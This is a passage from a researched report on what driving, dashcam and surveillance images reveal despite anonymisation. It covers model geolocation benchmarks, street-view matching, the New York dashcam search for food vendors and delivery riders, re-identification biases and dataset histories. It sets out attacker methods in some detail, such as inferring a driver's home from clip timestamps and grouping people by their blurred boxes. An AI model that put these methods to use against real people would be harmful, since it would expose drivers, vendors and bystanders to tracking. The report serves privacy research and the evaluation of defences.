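The models and pictures differ from row to row, but outside Cityscapes the share located within 1 km is always around a fifth to a quarter. The Cityscapes figure is more than twice as high. Memorisation may explain some of the difference, and so may the compact German towns full of signs, but the available tests cannot separate the two. The lower figures are the safer guide for new dashcam footage, and they suggest that a model could place about one frame in five within 1 km and more than half in roughly the right area.

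### Models against GeoGuessr players

GeoGuessr is an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark where they think it is. Anthropic compared its models with GeoGuessr players, using published data from 458 duels. The median error was 151 km for players in the Champion Division, the top 0.01%, and 1,714 km for those in the Gold Division. Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 had lower median errors than the champions, at 37.0 km and 47.2 km. Claude Opus 5, at 181 km, was close to the Master Division (174 km). Anthropic concluded that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photographs.

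The comparison is indirect because players and models looked at different pictures. Players could turn and move around the scene, which should have helped them, while the models saw one still photograph. But the Flickr photographs are not limited to roads, and if many of them show places that visitors like to photograph, they may be easier to locate than a random stretch of road.

Median error is also a poor guide to privacy risk. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had almost the same median error (384 km and 385 km), but Kimi K3 placed 16.7% of the photographs within 1 km and Sonnet 5 only 9.9%. Postma and Ramalho found the same weakness in GeoGuessr's scoring system, which gives nearly equal points to guesses 500 m and 5 km away. They added a logarithmic score, in which cutting the error from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km.

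An attacker also has to know which guesses are right, and a model's own confidence may not help much. In Jin and colleagues' check, Qwen3.5-122B gave high confidence ratings for 73% of the images, although its median error was 95 km. Postma and Ramalho found no model close to perfect at naming the exact spot, and they argue that people are still needed to confirm a location. This limits an attacker who must be right about one picture more than someone going through thousands of frames, who can compare each suggested place with street-level photographs and keep only the matches.

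### How fast the models have improved

In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (February 2025), Jay, Nguyen and colleagues tested models on 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries. They picked a random point within 10 km of each city's location and pointed the camera in a random direction. The best model, OpenAI's o1, had a median error of about 183 km and named the right city for 14% of the images. Eight volunteers with little or no GeoGuessr experience had a median error of 3,737 km.

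*GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. A model could turn the camera or move along the road, taking up to eight actions including its final guess. Gemini 3 Flash reached a median error of 5 km and named the right city 50.1% of the time. Given only a single composite of four views from the starting point, it had a median error of 118.5 km and named the right city 39.5% of the time.

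The fall in median error from 118.5 km to 5 km overstates the gain from exploring, because once a model gets slightly more than half of the cities right, its median guess lies inside the correct city and the median error drops sharply. The ten-point rise in correct cities is a better measure of the improvement. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty. The six volunteers in the 2026 test had a median error of 996 km, far lower than that of the volunteers in the earlier test, though they could also move around and some had played before. The models have clearly improved since early 2025, but these figures do not show exactly how much.

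Extra views matter for driving datasets, which often contain video or long runs of frames. Jin and colleagues tested single frames, but an attacker with a whole clip gets more views of the same neighbourhood, although the driver has chosen the route and the camera faces the same way throughout. Jay and colleagues also found that extra views helped. GPT-4o received a new view of the scene with each guess, and by the fifth its average error had fallen by 28.1%. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the improvement levelled off after about five actions.

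### Matching a frame against a street-view database

An attacker can also look for a photograph of the same place that already has coordinates, instead of reasoning about clues. *PPEDCRF* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack on dashcam video. The attacker has a frame without GPS data and a large database of street-view images with known positions. A model extracts features from every image, and the attacker ranks the database images by how similar their features are to the frame's.

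In a simplified example, an image's features are three numbers whose squares add up to one. Real features have hundreds of numbers. The dashcam frame has features (0.8, 0.6, 0), database image A has (0.6, 0.8, 0), and database image B has (0.8, 0, 0.6). The similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, which is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for A and 0.64 for B. The attacker therefore looks at A first and reads off its geographic coordinates.

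If the match is correct, the error is no larger than the distance between the car and the nearest street-view image, which may be a few metres. However, the attack needs a database that covers the right street, and a frame can look quite different after roadworks, in snow or at night. An attacker can combine the two attacks by using a vision-language model to suggest a city and then searching only that city's images.

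A general reverse image search is a poor substitute. When Jay and colleagues gave GPT-4o the top ten Google Lens results for each picture, its average location error rose from 793 km to 1,469 km, which they attribute to the many irrelevant results.

The matching attack's success rate on real dashcam footage is still unclear. Ma and colleagues list a street-view database among their test materials but give no success rate for matching unprotected frames against it. In a rewritten version a month later, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) ran a smaller test on short video sequences. They formed 12 pairs of similar-looking sequences, treated each pair as one location, and tested whether a model could match a frame from one sequence to the other sequence in its pair, among 48 candidates. ResNet18, an image-recognition model, ranked the correct candidate first in 8 of 12 cases (66.7%), compared with about 2%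 expected by chance.

That figure is not a reliable estimate of the danger, because the researchers used ResNet18 to choose the pairs, which partly explains its success. The seven other models ranked the right candidate first in at most a third of cases, and MixVPR, a model designed to recognise places, scored zero. MixVPR may not have been wrong, though, because the researchers paired the sequences by appearance and did not check by GPS that both halves showed the same place. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a large street-view test is still missing.

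### Models that learned the map

Mapping research offers older evidence that driving images reveal location. Online-mapping models use a car's sensor data to draw the lane lines, kerbs and crossings around it. Their scores on nuScenes and Argoverse 2 are inflated because the training and test places overlap. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Localization Is All You Evaluate* that more than 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes lay within 5 m of a training sample. In Argoverse 2 the share was 40%.

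When Lilja and colleagues divided the data so that training and test places no longer overlapped, some models lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a standard accuracy score that runs from 0 to 100. Some of that loss may come from unfamiliar kinds of junction, but the result still suggests that models can learn to recognise locations from driving data even when that is not their task. This applies only to streets in the training data.

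OpenStreetView-5M (Astruc, Dufour and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset for training models to locate images. It contains more than 5.1 million street-level images from 225 countries and territories, each with its coordinates. The training and test images are kept strictly apart so that models cannot succeed by memorising places. The images come from Mapillary and resemble those in a driving dataset, so an attacker can use a model trained on them to locate car-detection images without modifying the model.

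### Is a public road a secret?

Locating driving images arguably matters little, because anyone can stand on a public road and look at it. Some driving datasets, including Cityscapes and BDD100K, also publish their images' coordinates, so an attacker does not need a model to locate them.

The objection is strongest for a dataset that researchers recorded with their own vehicle. The Cityscapes car was not on anyone's daily commute, so placing one of its frames within 0.5 km reveals little about the driver. A 0.5 km radius is also imprecise, since it covers about 0.8 km², where about 2,400 people would live in a city with 3,000 people per square kilometre.

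In footage from private drivers, the private fact is that a particular person was on the road at a particular time. Suppose a driver contributes sixty time-stamped clips over a month. On most weekdays the first clip starts near the same junction at about 7:40, and the last one ends there shortly after six. A model that locates only a fifth of the frames correctly would still produce a cluster around that junction, which would point to the driver's home. The clips in between would show where the driver works and which days they go somewhere else. Anthropic used a similar rule in a test on old tweets. It found the small area from which each person sent most of their messages and treated its centre as their home. The attacker would need to know that the clips came from the same driver, but *DriveDNA* has shown that models can sometimes match a driver's trips.

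People outside the car have less say in whether they are recorded. A frame that shows someone entering a clinic, a place of worship or a lawyer's office reveals more once an attacker knows which building it is and when the picture was taken. Some sites need protection even if nobody is in the picture, such as a shelter for people escaping violence, whose address may be private even though it is on a public street. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists identification, tracking and gendered threats among the risks of AI geolocation.

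Scale also matters, because a passer-by sees a street once, while someone with a dataset can search every street in it, for every person and at every hour. Anthropic makes this point about intelligence work, where much of what protects people "is not secrecy so much as cost", because analysts take a long time to search through pictures and connect them. A model that can quickly suggest a location for each frame removes much of that protection, even though every road in the dataset was already public.

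Whether to publish coordinates therefore depends on who was driving and what the camera passed. A publisher who withholds coordinates to protect volunteer drivers also needs to test how closely a model can locate the first and last frames of each trip, which are most likely to show the driver's street.

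## What do blurred dashcam images still reveal about people?

Blurring makes pedestrians in dashcam images hard to recognise, but the images can still show what those people do and which groups they belong to. The main evidence is a 2025 study in which Franchi and colleagues searched New York dashcam images for food trucks and delivery riders, as a police force might. They did not try to identify anyone.

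### Searching 25 million images

The researchers collected 25,232,608 dashcam images from Nexar between August 2023 and January 2024. An average of 3,444 new images appeared every 15 minutes, over an area of about 350 square miles (907 km²). Nexar had blurred the pedestrians, covering the whole body with a box in at least some images. The researchers could not check whether the images were a random sample of what Nexar's cameras had recorded.

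Few of the pictures show a food truck, so labelling a random sample by hand would have been slow. The researchers used a vision-language model, Cambrian-13B, to check about 560,000 random images for food trucks, and it flagged 2,903. Two of the researchers then checked about 2,000 of these by eye and found that roughly 70% did show one. (Their counts, 1,496 right and 645 wrong, add up to 2,141.) Many of the mistakes were outdoor dining sheds with LED signs, or lorries with pictures of food on the side.

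The researchers used the checked images, plus 50,000 that Cambrian had rejected, to train and test a small object detector called YOLOv11. They needed a small model because Cambrian took about two seconds per image and would have taken some 19 months to process the whole collection on one graphics processor. The detector processed 192 images a second and finished in 36 hours. Including 2.3 days of screening with Cambrian, 4 hours of labelling and 44 hours of training, the whole search took less than six days.

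An earlier Cornell Tech team searched nearly 25 million Nexar photographs from 2020 for police cars and needed 9,449 examples to train its model, according to Gothamist's *NYPD does not report where it deploys police*. The food-truck detector had about 1,500 confirmed pictures of food trucks for both training and testing.

Franchi and colleagues looked for delivery riders with Cambrian, without using the detector. They asked it the question about a box on a cyclist's back for each of 500,000 random images and treated its answers as correct. They then mapped where riders gathered between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They also searched for nurses, police officers, protesters, dog owners and people in religious dress, but give only example pictures of these groups and no accuracy figures.

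### How accurate was the search?

The detector gives each detection a confidence score, and the user sets the minimum score that counts. With a threshold of 0.205, the detector flagged 196,183 images, or 0.8% of the collection. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, it had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.50 on the test images.

Precision is the share of flagged images that are correct, and recall is the share of all real cases that the detector finds. Suppose 1,000 test images show a food truck. At the stricter threshold, the detector finds 500 of them, so its recall is 50%. It also wrongly flags about 56 other images, so its precision is about 90%. At a lower threshold, it finds more trucks but also wrongly flags more images.

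The precision of 0.90 does not apply to the 196,183 flagged images, because the two figures come from different thresholds. Franchi and colleagues do not say how many images the detector flagged at the 0.7 threshold. There are also far fewer trucks than flagged images. New York has issued only about 500 food truck permits, so even with many unlicensed trucks, most of the flagged images must show a truck that appears in other flagged images.

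The recall of 0.50 is probably too high for the whole collection, because the known food trucks in the test set were ones that Cambrian had already recognised, and Cambrian missed many. The researchers found food trucks in three of 200 images that Cambrian had rejected. If that rate of 1.5% held for all 557,602 rejected images, Cambrian missed about 8,400 images with food trucks and found about 2,000, or one in five overall. With only three cases, this estimate is uncertain, and the true share could be anywhere from under a tenth to about half. In two of the three, a blurred pedestrian partly or almost entirely covered the truck, so blurring people accidentally hid some trucks.

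A detector recall of 0.50 gives little protection to a truck that many cars pass. If the misses are independent, the detector will miss the truck in all of five photographs only about 3% of the time. A truck that is hard to recognise in one photograph may be hard to recognise in the others too, so the real figure may be higher.

The researchers checked 500 of Cambrian's positive answers for delivery riders and estimated a precision of about 0.70, so about three in ten of the "riders" on the map were something else. They did not report recall. These errors matter little for finding the busiest streets, provided they do not cluster, but they could lead the police to stop a cyclist by mistake.

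### Is 127 feet close?

Franchi and colleagues also compared their detections with the city's records of food truck vending violations from the same months. The median distance from a violation to the nearest high-confidence detection was 127 feet (39 m). They present this as a sign that the images cover the places where violations happen.

The number means little without knowing how close a detection would be by chance. If N detections lie at random over an area A, the probability of finding none within a distance r of a given spot is about exp(−πr²N/A). Setting this to one half gives the median distance to the nearest detection:

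r = √(A ln 2 / (πN)).

If 196,183 detections were scattered at random over 350.3 square miles, the median distance from a violation to the nearest one would be about 105 feet, less than the 127 feet in the study. The comparison is not quite fair, because the study used only high-confidence detections, of which there were fewer. With 50,000 detections, the median distance would be 208 feet by chance, and with about 134,000 it would be 127 feet.

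But detections cluster, because dashcams record streets and both food trucks and inspectors tend to be on busy ones. If the detections and violations were all in the same quarter of the area, the density there would be four times as high, and the distance expected by chance would halve from 208 feet to 104. So 127 feet could be better than chance, no better, or worse, depending on how many detections there are and how they cluster.

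The paper gives no such baseline. It also reports no matching by date, so the nearest detection may be from a different month than the violation. A more informative test would count only detections from the same day as the violation and compare the distances with those from other addresses on the same shopping streets. Detections and violations overlap on the paper's map of Jackson Heights, in Queens, but some overlap is expected because the area is a known centre of unlicensed vending.

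There are plenty of images near places with many violations, which may be enough for an inspector who wants to look at those streets from a desk. But the 127-foot distance does not show that the detector can find vendors the city doesn't already know about.

### Why a group can be the target

A food truck's location can be sensitive even though its owner wants customers to see it, because the owner may not want the police to have a record of where and when it operates. According to figures that Franchi and colleagues cite, about 75% of New York's mobile food vendors have no permit, and 96% of its 23,000 street vendors are immigrants. In 2023 the police issued vendors over 1,200 criminal summonses and took them to criminal court almost six times as often as in 2019. The researchers say they chose groups that risk civil rather than criminal penalties, which seems inconsistent with those summonses.

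An inspector can fine a vendor without knowing the vendor's name in advance. Franchi and colleagues quote Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 2014 that people who are not identifiable may still be "reachable". The city's 65,000 to 122,000 food delivery workers are exposed in a similar way. Police have cracked down on illegal mopeds, and thieves have taken electric bicycles worth up to $3,000, so a map of lunchtime gathering points could help either group find the workers.

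Philosophers described this problem before dashcam collections existed. In 1999 Anton Vedder used the term "categorical privacy" for the concern that data mining leads others to judge people by the characteristics of a group instead of their own. Michele Loi and Markus Christen later distinguished two meanings of group privacy: keeping what members tell one another within the group, and limiting what outsiders can infer about people who share some feature. The New York search threatens the second kind. The people it targets may not know each other or think of themselves as a group, which makes it hard for them to object together.

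Franchi and colleagues describe other hypothetical harms, such as staffing agencies working out nurses' shifts from pictures taken outside hospitals, or hate groups finding images of Muslims or Hasidic Jews near nightlife. Mistakes can also harm people, since someone standing near a demonstration may look like part of it.

Police are interested in dashcams, however. In August 2026, *Flock pitched turning 350,000 Uber and Lyft drivers into a roaming surveillance* (Constantin, 2026) described a presentation to Georgia's attorney general's office by Flock, which runs a network of number-plate cameras for police. Flock proposed to read plates through Nexar dashcams in roughly 350,000 rideshare and delivery vehicles. Flock says the deal never went ahead.

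### Other ways to find a group

Franchi and colleagues list five methods that an attacker could use on street images with times and coordinates.

| Method | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Asks a ready-made model to look for something, without labelling any images | Searching for "umbrellas" |
| Supervised | Has people label some images, then trains a model on them | Labelling protesters or food vendors |
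| Clustering | Sorts images by the similarity of their features, then names each cluster by eye | A cluster of colourful trucks |
| Known-event matching | Pulls out the images from the time and place of a known event | A protest |
| Geofencing | Pulls out the images from a chosen area and studies them | A block known for street vendors |

The food-truck search combined zero-shot screening with supervised training, and the delivery-rider search was purely zero-shot. The researchers did not test the other three.

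Known-event matching and geofencing use times and coordinates and do not depend on recognising anybody, so blurring people more heavily would not stop them. Withholding the coordinates would only partly help, since vision-language models can often work out roughly where a street picture was taken.

Clustering can even use the blurred boxes themselves. A blurred box over a construction worker in a high-visibility vest is still partly bright green, and an algorithm could group all such boxes together. Franchi and colleagues show a New York traffic officer under a full-body blur who is still recognisable as a traffic officer because of the neon green, the black trousers and the position at the corner of a junction. In another picture the people are blurred, but a viewer can tell from the surroundings that they are at a farmers' market.

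### Grillo v. Google

The Canadian Street View case involved a different risk, recognition by people who already know the person. The picture, from March 2009, showed Maria Pia Grillo leaning forward in a low-cut top on the steps of her Montreal home. Colleagues recognised her despite the blurring, and the judge found that she had suffered "malicious comments and humiliation" at work, according to Mic's *Google Fined Over Snapping Street View Photo of Woman's Cleavage*. She had asked for C$45,000 and received C$2,250.

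News reports differ on which detail identified her. The Irish Times' *Google fined for Street View images of woman's cleavage* reports that she said it was her house and her car's number plate. 9to5Google reports that the court accepted that sitting outside her own home was enough to identify her, and that Google later blurred the whole house. Nexar's full-body blur would have spared her much of the embarrassment, but anyone who knew the address could still have guessed who was on the steps.

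A picture can also expose a household when no people are visible. In a letter, Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (2013), described a complaint from a man whose house appeared on Street View with its address visible and two police cars parked in front. The cars suggested that the police had been called to his home.

Another Quebec case is closer to group privacy. A magazine editor photographed a woman in a niqab at a flea market and used the picture for an article on the growing number of niqabs in Quebec City. The court awarded the woman and her husband C$7,000, according to the lawyer Éloïse Gratton in *A picture is worth a thousand words*. The editor had used her as an example of a group, but she won under her personal right to her image. Neither this ruling nor the one in Grillo's case offers much protection to thousands of food vendors whose trucks appear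 on a map.

### What later studies add

Later work mostly supports the view that hiding faces and plates is not enough. In *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues (2026) cite the New York study and look for indirect identifiers, which are details other than bodies and number plates that could help identify someone. Their system found 1,107 such details in 1,525 Cityscapes images, of which 57.4% were markings on vehicles and 37.8% were signs and other text. They did not check these results against human judgement, so the count is only a rough guide.

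Their system also replaces each person with a generated one in randomly coloured clothes. This makes it harder to match someone across pictures, but the instructions keep a uniformed person in uniform. A police officer would therefore become a different police officer, and the person's group would be as visible as before. *StablePrivacy* (2026), which also replaces whole bodies, keeps the general type and colour of the clothing. Neither method was tested against an attacker trying to identify which groups people belong to.

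Park, Sayom and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, tested whether blurred faces can still be told apart. They took face-blurred video from one camera at a street junction, cut each person's track into pieces, and tried to match the pieces using only the look of the blurred face. Their corrected score was 0.868, where chance is 0.500. A blurred face can therefore still help link sightings of the same person over a short time, though this doesn't reveal the person's name, and the test covered only one camera and one recording.

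Park and colleagues also dispute how to interpret such results. The video's publishers truthfully said that they had blurred the faces, but they never promised that nobody could infer anything from what was left, so a successful inference does not show that they broke a promise. The same reasoning would apply to a dashcam company that promises only to blur pedestrians. But the harm to a food vendor is the same whether or not anyone broke a promise, which is a reason to ask for promises about what others can infer.

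None of these papers repeats the New York search, so its accuracy figures come from one study. Franchi and colleagues said they would delete their trained models to prevent misuse, which also keeps others from checking them. Cambrian dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. Jin and colleagues test recent models on inferring the relationships between people in a picture.

### What Franchi and colleagues recommend

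Dashcam images have good uses, which heavier blurring would hamper. Shapira, Franchi and Ju (2024), in *Fingerprinting New York City's Scaffolding Problem with Longitudinal Dashcam Data*, used 29 million dashcam images from the same months to find scaffolding that had stood for too long. Franchi and colleagues therefore want most of the protection to come from controlling who uses the images and for what:

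- Universities should set up bodies to review research on street images, because existing ethics boards often exempt it. An earlier study of police deployments was exempt.
- Providers should share images only for stated purposes and after a risk assessment, and a central database should record each agreement.
- Researchers should survey what people consider acceptable, using short scenarios that vary who receives the images and why.
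- Engineers should build blurring tools that judge what a viewer could infer from the whole scene and adjust the blurring to match.

The rules on sharing depend on the provider's cooperation, and Nexar's record gives some reason to doubt it. Nexar sells access to blurred images as "virtual CCTV cameras", according to 404 Media's *This Company Turns Dashcams into 'Virtual CCTV Cameras.' Then Hackers Got In*. It also publishes a map of its customers' dashcam images. The 404 Media journalist who reported on the map contacted several customers and told the radio station KJZZ that the three or so who replied had not known it existed (*A hacker accessed Nexar dash camera videos*, 2025).

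Blurring also protects only the copies that the company blurs. The hacker who broke into Nexar gained access to terabytes of video from inside customers' cars, including footage of a parent soothing a baby and of a driver who appeared to be heading for the entrance to the CIA's headquarters.

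## What does surveillance footage reveal that its task does not need?

A surveillance camera records one spot for months or years, so its footage can show when people pass, who walks with them and where they go next. Most models trained on this footage need much less information. Researchers have studied this leakage less than leakage from driving images, and much of the evidence comes from related material, such as cropped pictures of pedestrians or videos people filmed of their own lives.

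### What the usual tasks need

Person detection means drawing a box around each person. This requires a human shape that stands out from the scene, but not the person's face, the colour of their coat or the street they are on.

Re-identification starts with a cropped picture of one person. A model turns it into features, compares them with the features of pictures from other cameras, and ranks those pictures by similarity. Faces are often too small to help, so the model needs information about clothing, hair, build and bags. It should ignore the background, because that changes from one camera to the next.

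Anomaly detection flags unusual events, such as a fall or an abandoned suitcase. Engineers commonly train a model on ordinary footage and use it to flag departures from that footage. Detection depends on movement and some of the background, since a bicycle is normal on a road but unusual on a station platform. A platform edge is therefore useful for anomaly detection, even though it is irrelevant to re-identification.

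### What a fixed camera adds

DukeMTMC, a dataset of pedestrian footage from Duke University, was made for tracking people from one camera to the next. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) describes more than 14 hours of synchronised video from eight campus cameras, showing about 2,000 students. It includes a map of the cameras, and anyone who recognises a camera's view knows where all its frames were taken. The footage shows some students entering the university's chapel, which hints at their religion, although people also visit chapels for other reasons.

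Harvey also concluded from the timestamps that the footage was probably recorded on the afternoon of 14 March 2014, between about 4:12 and 5:54. Harvey checked this date against the weather in Durham that day, which supports it without confirming it. This check reverses the method of Jacobs and colleagues, who used known times and weather to find a webcam's location.

Clothing is useful for tracking someone over an afternoon, because few people change clothes between lectures, but it also gives clues about where the footage was recorded. *Large-scale Training Data Search for Object Re-identification* (2023) shows that re-identification datasets differ in clothing styles, camera angles and backgrounds depending on where researchers collected them. Footage also shows who people are with. In 2017, the researchers who made DukeMTMC published a method for tracking social groups within and across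 cameras, partly for security uses.

Routines can single out a person whose face is blurred. Suppose 2,000 people use a campus, and one in ten of them passes a given camera in a given ten-minute period. An attacker who knows where a student was at three different times can expect to narrow the 2,000 to about three people, the student and two others who match by chance. This assumes that the three sightings are independent and that the attacker can link each person's appearances. DukeMTMC probably covers a single afternoon, so it can show a walk across campus, but showing a weekly routine would take a longer recording, such as a full term.

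### Matching people by what is behind them

Re-identification pictures are tight crops around one person, but the strips of background at the edges still affect the matching. Tian, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Eliminating Background-bias for Robust Person Re-identification*, tested this on CUHK03, a dataset from two cameras, and Market-1501, from six. They used a model to separate people from backgrounds and made three altered versions of each picture:

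- the background alone, with the person filled in with a flat average colour
- the person alone, with the background filled in the same way
- the person in front of a random picture from the internet

They trained one model on the original pictures and one on each altered version, then tested all four models on all four kinds of picture. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the first-ranked picture shows the right person.

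On CUHK03, the model trained on original pictures lost 10.3 points when the backgrounds were flat and 28.4 points when they were random. With the people filled in, it still found the right person 5.3% of the time, much better than chance. The model trained on backgrounds alone reached 37.1% on the same pictures and 25.9% on the originals. The 37.1% is a better guide to what an attacker could get by training a model on backgrounds, since the 5.3% reflects only what an ordinary model picks up from them by accident.

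Tian and colleagues found that pictures of the same person in these datasets usually have similar backgrounds, which may explain how a background could identify someone at a different camera. One likely reason for the similarity is that the cameras are close together and people pass them within minutes, in the same light. The filled-in pictures also keep the person's outline, so some of the 37.1% may reflect build, posture or the shape of a bag.

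The model trained with random backgrounds did about equally well on original, flat and random backgrounds, and lost only 2 to 3 points on the originals. Re-identification therefore hardly needs the background. *Person Re-Identification* (2022) tested four other models, and all of them lost accuracy when the background was masked. Some of that loss may have come from the masking itself, because the models had been trained on unmasked pictures.

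### When a matching score measures place

Features can also contain information about the camera. Suppose a model describes each picture with two numbers, the first depending on clothing and the second on the camera. Alice is (1, 4) at the gate and (1, 0) at the library, and Ben is (3, 4) at the gate. Alice's two pictures are 4 apart, but the two gate pictures are only 2 apart. A search for pictures similar to Alice's gate picture would rank Ben's gate picture above Alice's library picture, because the same camera took both gate pictures.

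A simple correction is to subtract each camera's average from its features. The averages are (2, 4) at the gate and (2, 0) at the library, so Alice becomes (−1, 0) in both places and Ben becomes (1, 0). The search then finds the right person. But an attacker could tell from the uncorrected features which camera took each picture.

Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, measured this effect in real models. They grouped pictures with similar features and scored how closely the groups matched the cameras, from 0 (no relation) to 100 (identical). Even grouping the pictures perfectly by person can score above zero, because not everyone walks past every camera. The table shows three of the models, all trained on the MSMT17 dataset.

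| | MSMT17 training pictures | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | PersonX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC, trained without identity labels | 34.7 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 20.6 |
| TransReID, trained with them | 24.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| SOLIDER, trained with them | 23.2 | 7.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Perfect matching | 21.1 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that models have a large camera bias on datasets they were not trained on. The bias is clear for CC, but SOLIDER stays within three points of perfect matching throughout. A low score also doesn't prove that the camera's trace is gone, since an attacker could train a model to look for it. In one model with 384 numbers per picture, correcting the 50 that varied most between cameras gave about half of the possible improvement in matching, so the trace was concentrated in a small part of the features.

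Location lowers a re-identification score when the model matches someone to strangers at the same camera, and raises it when the same person's backgrounds look alike. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) reports that benchmarks usually count only matches between different cameras. This removes the easiest way to score by recognising the wall behind someone, but not the similar light and surroundings in Tian and colleagues' data. The drivers in *DriveDNA* were also much harder to match when driving conditions were similar.

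### MITS: 1,100 traffic cameras

Traffic cameras show the whole road, so their images reveal more about a place than cropped images of pedestrians do. *MITS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pairs 170,400 images, collected over four years from about 1,100 traffic cameras, with five million questions and answers. A vision-language model trained on this data learns to report events such as accidents, spilled loads, fires and traffic jams.

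The makers used automatic detectors to find number plates and faces, then blurred and pixelated them. They also blurred text the camera system had printed on the picture, such as camera numbers and junction names. This goes further than the usual blurring because it treats the camera's location as private.

The footage still shows the road layout, the roadside, the weather, the light and people's clothing. Zhao and colleagues chart the road types, weather and times of day. One of the dataset's five tasks, background analysis, includes questions about unusual weather, so weather is part of what the model has to learn, and removing it would damage the dataset.

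The events in a picture can also reveal the camera's location. If a picture shows an overturned lorry blocking a motorway, a news report may give the road and the date. An attacker who matches the picture to the report has located the camera and every other picture from it, about 155 on average. The makers work for the telecoms company China Unicom, which suggests where an attacker could start looking.

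A few missed labels could also reveal where a camera is. If the text detector missed the printed location in 1% of pictures, independently, the chance of at least one miss among a camera's 155 pictures would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁵, or about 79%. In practice, misses probably cluster at particular cameras, because each camera's text looks the same every time, so fewer cameras would be exposed. In describing their privacy measures, Zhao and colleagues report no error rate for the detectors and no test of whether someone could still locate the cameras.

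### Sensors that record only changes

Some engineers hope to avoid the problem with event cameras, in which each pixel records only when its brightness rises or falls, so the data contains no colour or texture. Mocanu (2026) tested what models could recover from this data without first reconstructing images from it in *Structural Information Leakage in Event-Based Camera Streams Without Explicit Reconstruction*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

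Mocanu collected the changes over periods of typically 40 or 50 milliseconds and trained models to label what was in each part of the scene. The score was the overlap between the model's region and the true region, divided by the total area the two covered. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5.

On driving data from Zurich, the models scored 0.89 to 0.94 for road and pavement, 0.78 to 0.82 for buildings and sky, at most 0.18 for vehicles, and at most 0.03 for people. The people were rare and small, so their low score is weak evidence about privacy. The road score may be too high, because the road fills much the same part of every frame and a model can partly guess where it is.

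The models did much better on PEDRo, a dataset for detecting people from robots. They had to draw a box around each person and scored between 0.38 and 0.57, with the best results from the longest periods. Other researchers' pretrained models could also estimate the rough distance of objects and the movement in the driving scenes.

These results don't transfer directly to surveillance. An event camera in a moving car records events across the whole scene, but a fixed one would record little of a still background and mostly capture whatever moves, including people. It might therefore hide the place better than the Zurich data did, while still showing where people were and how they moved. Earlier research that Mocanu cites has also used event data to match people across views.

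### What models infer from everyday video

*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what vision-language models can work out about people from video. It used 508 videos, with a median length of about 26 seconds, that 58 people in China had posted online. Seven models had to infer seven facts about the person who made each video, and could answer "unknown". Sixty volunteers did the same task, each on ten videos.

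The researchers call the models "superhuman", but that depends on leaving out the "unknown" answers. The table shows the most accurate model for each fact. Multiplying its accuracy by the share of videos it answered gives the share of all videos it got right.

| Fact | Right when the model answered | Videos it answered | Right out of all videos | Volunteers, right out of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
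| Gender | 88% | 43% | 38% | 67% |
| Age group | 73% | 66% | 48% | 56% |
| Education | 57% | 71% | 41% | 38% |
| Marital status | 88% | 10% | 9% | 48% |
| Income | 58% | 29% | 17% | 23% |
| Location | 45% | 30% | 13% | 21% |
| Occupation | 68% | 43% | 29% | 30% |

Across all videos, the most accurate model beat the volunteers only on education. Models that answered more often did better on some facts, and Qwen-VL-Max named the right location for about 28% of all videos. A fairer comparison would use only the videos that both the model and the volunteers answered. The volunteers also judged only about 100 of the 508 videos. Still, a model that answers only when it is likely to be right is useful to an attacker with thousands of videos, who can ignore the rest. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

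Video helped somewhat more than single frames for some facts. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, identified the correct age group 54% of the time from video and 47% from single frames. Its accuracy on marital status fell from 72% to 61% when the frames were shuffled, but it answered so few of those questions that the drop could be due to chance.

Some of the clues would never appear in surveillance footage. In one case the model guessed from the slow, low camera movements that the person filming was a woman, a clue an attacker could not get from a fixed camera. It also guessed that she was single because nobody else appeared in the video. This is weak evidence, but a surveillance camera would record it for everyone who walks past alone.

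### Less evidence than for driving

For driving images, Jin and colleagues measured how often models identify the street, and Franchi and colleagues searched 25 million pictures for particular groups. There seems to be no comparable published test on surveillance footage. The re-identification experiments use crops that leave out most of the scene, so they provide little evidence of how easily someone could locate a camera from a full frame. The webcam experiments did locate fixed cameras, but they are old and used cameras whose pictures were already online.

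In *SoK*, Amar, Moured and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for anonymising video and found that only a handful deal with several cameras filming the same scene, as surveillance systems often do. They warn that clothing, gait and background can still identify someone after the face and body have been altered.

This is partly because footage is hard to get. Zhao and colleagues stress this difficulty for road surveillance, and the MITS cameras are not public. Attackers may get footage more easily than researchers. In 2021, hackers got into the security company Verkada and could see live and archived video from more than 150,000 cameras in places such as hospitals, factories and prisons, according to Amar and colleagues.

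### DukeMTMC after its withdrawal

DukeMTMC is a rare case of surveillance footage that anyone could download. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that the dataset's makers used the footage without the consent of the people in it. They published it in 2016, and by June 2019 at least 175 other papers had cited and used it, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Do you have tips or questions about the Duke surveillance research?* (2019).

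Other researchers built new datasets from it. One contains cropped pictures for re-identification, another covers groups of people walking together, and a third labels attributes such as clothing and bags. The footage was also used in QMUL-SurvFace, a dataset for recognising faces at low resolution. The cameras were meant for tracking research, but the students' companions, clothes and faces became training data for other tasks.

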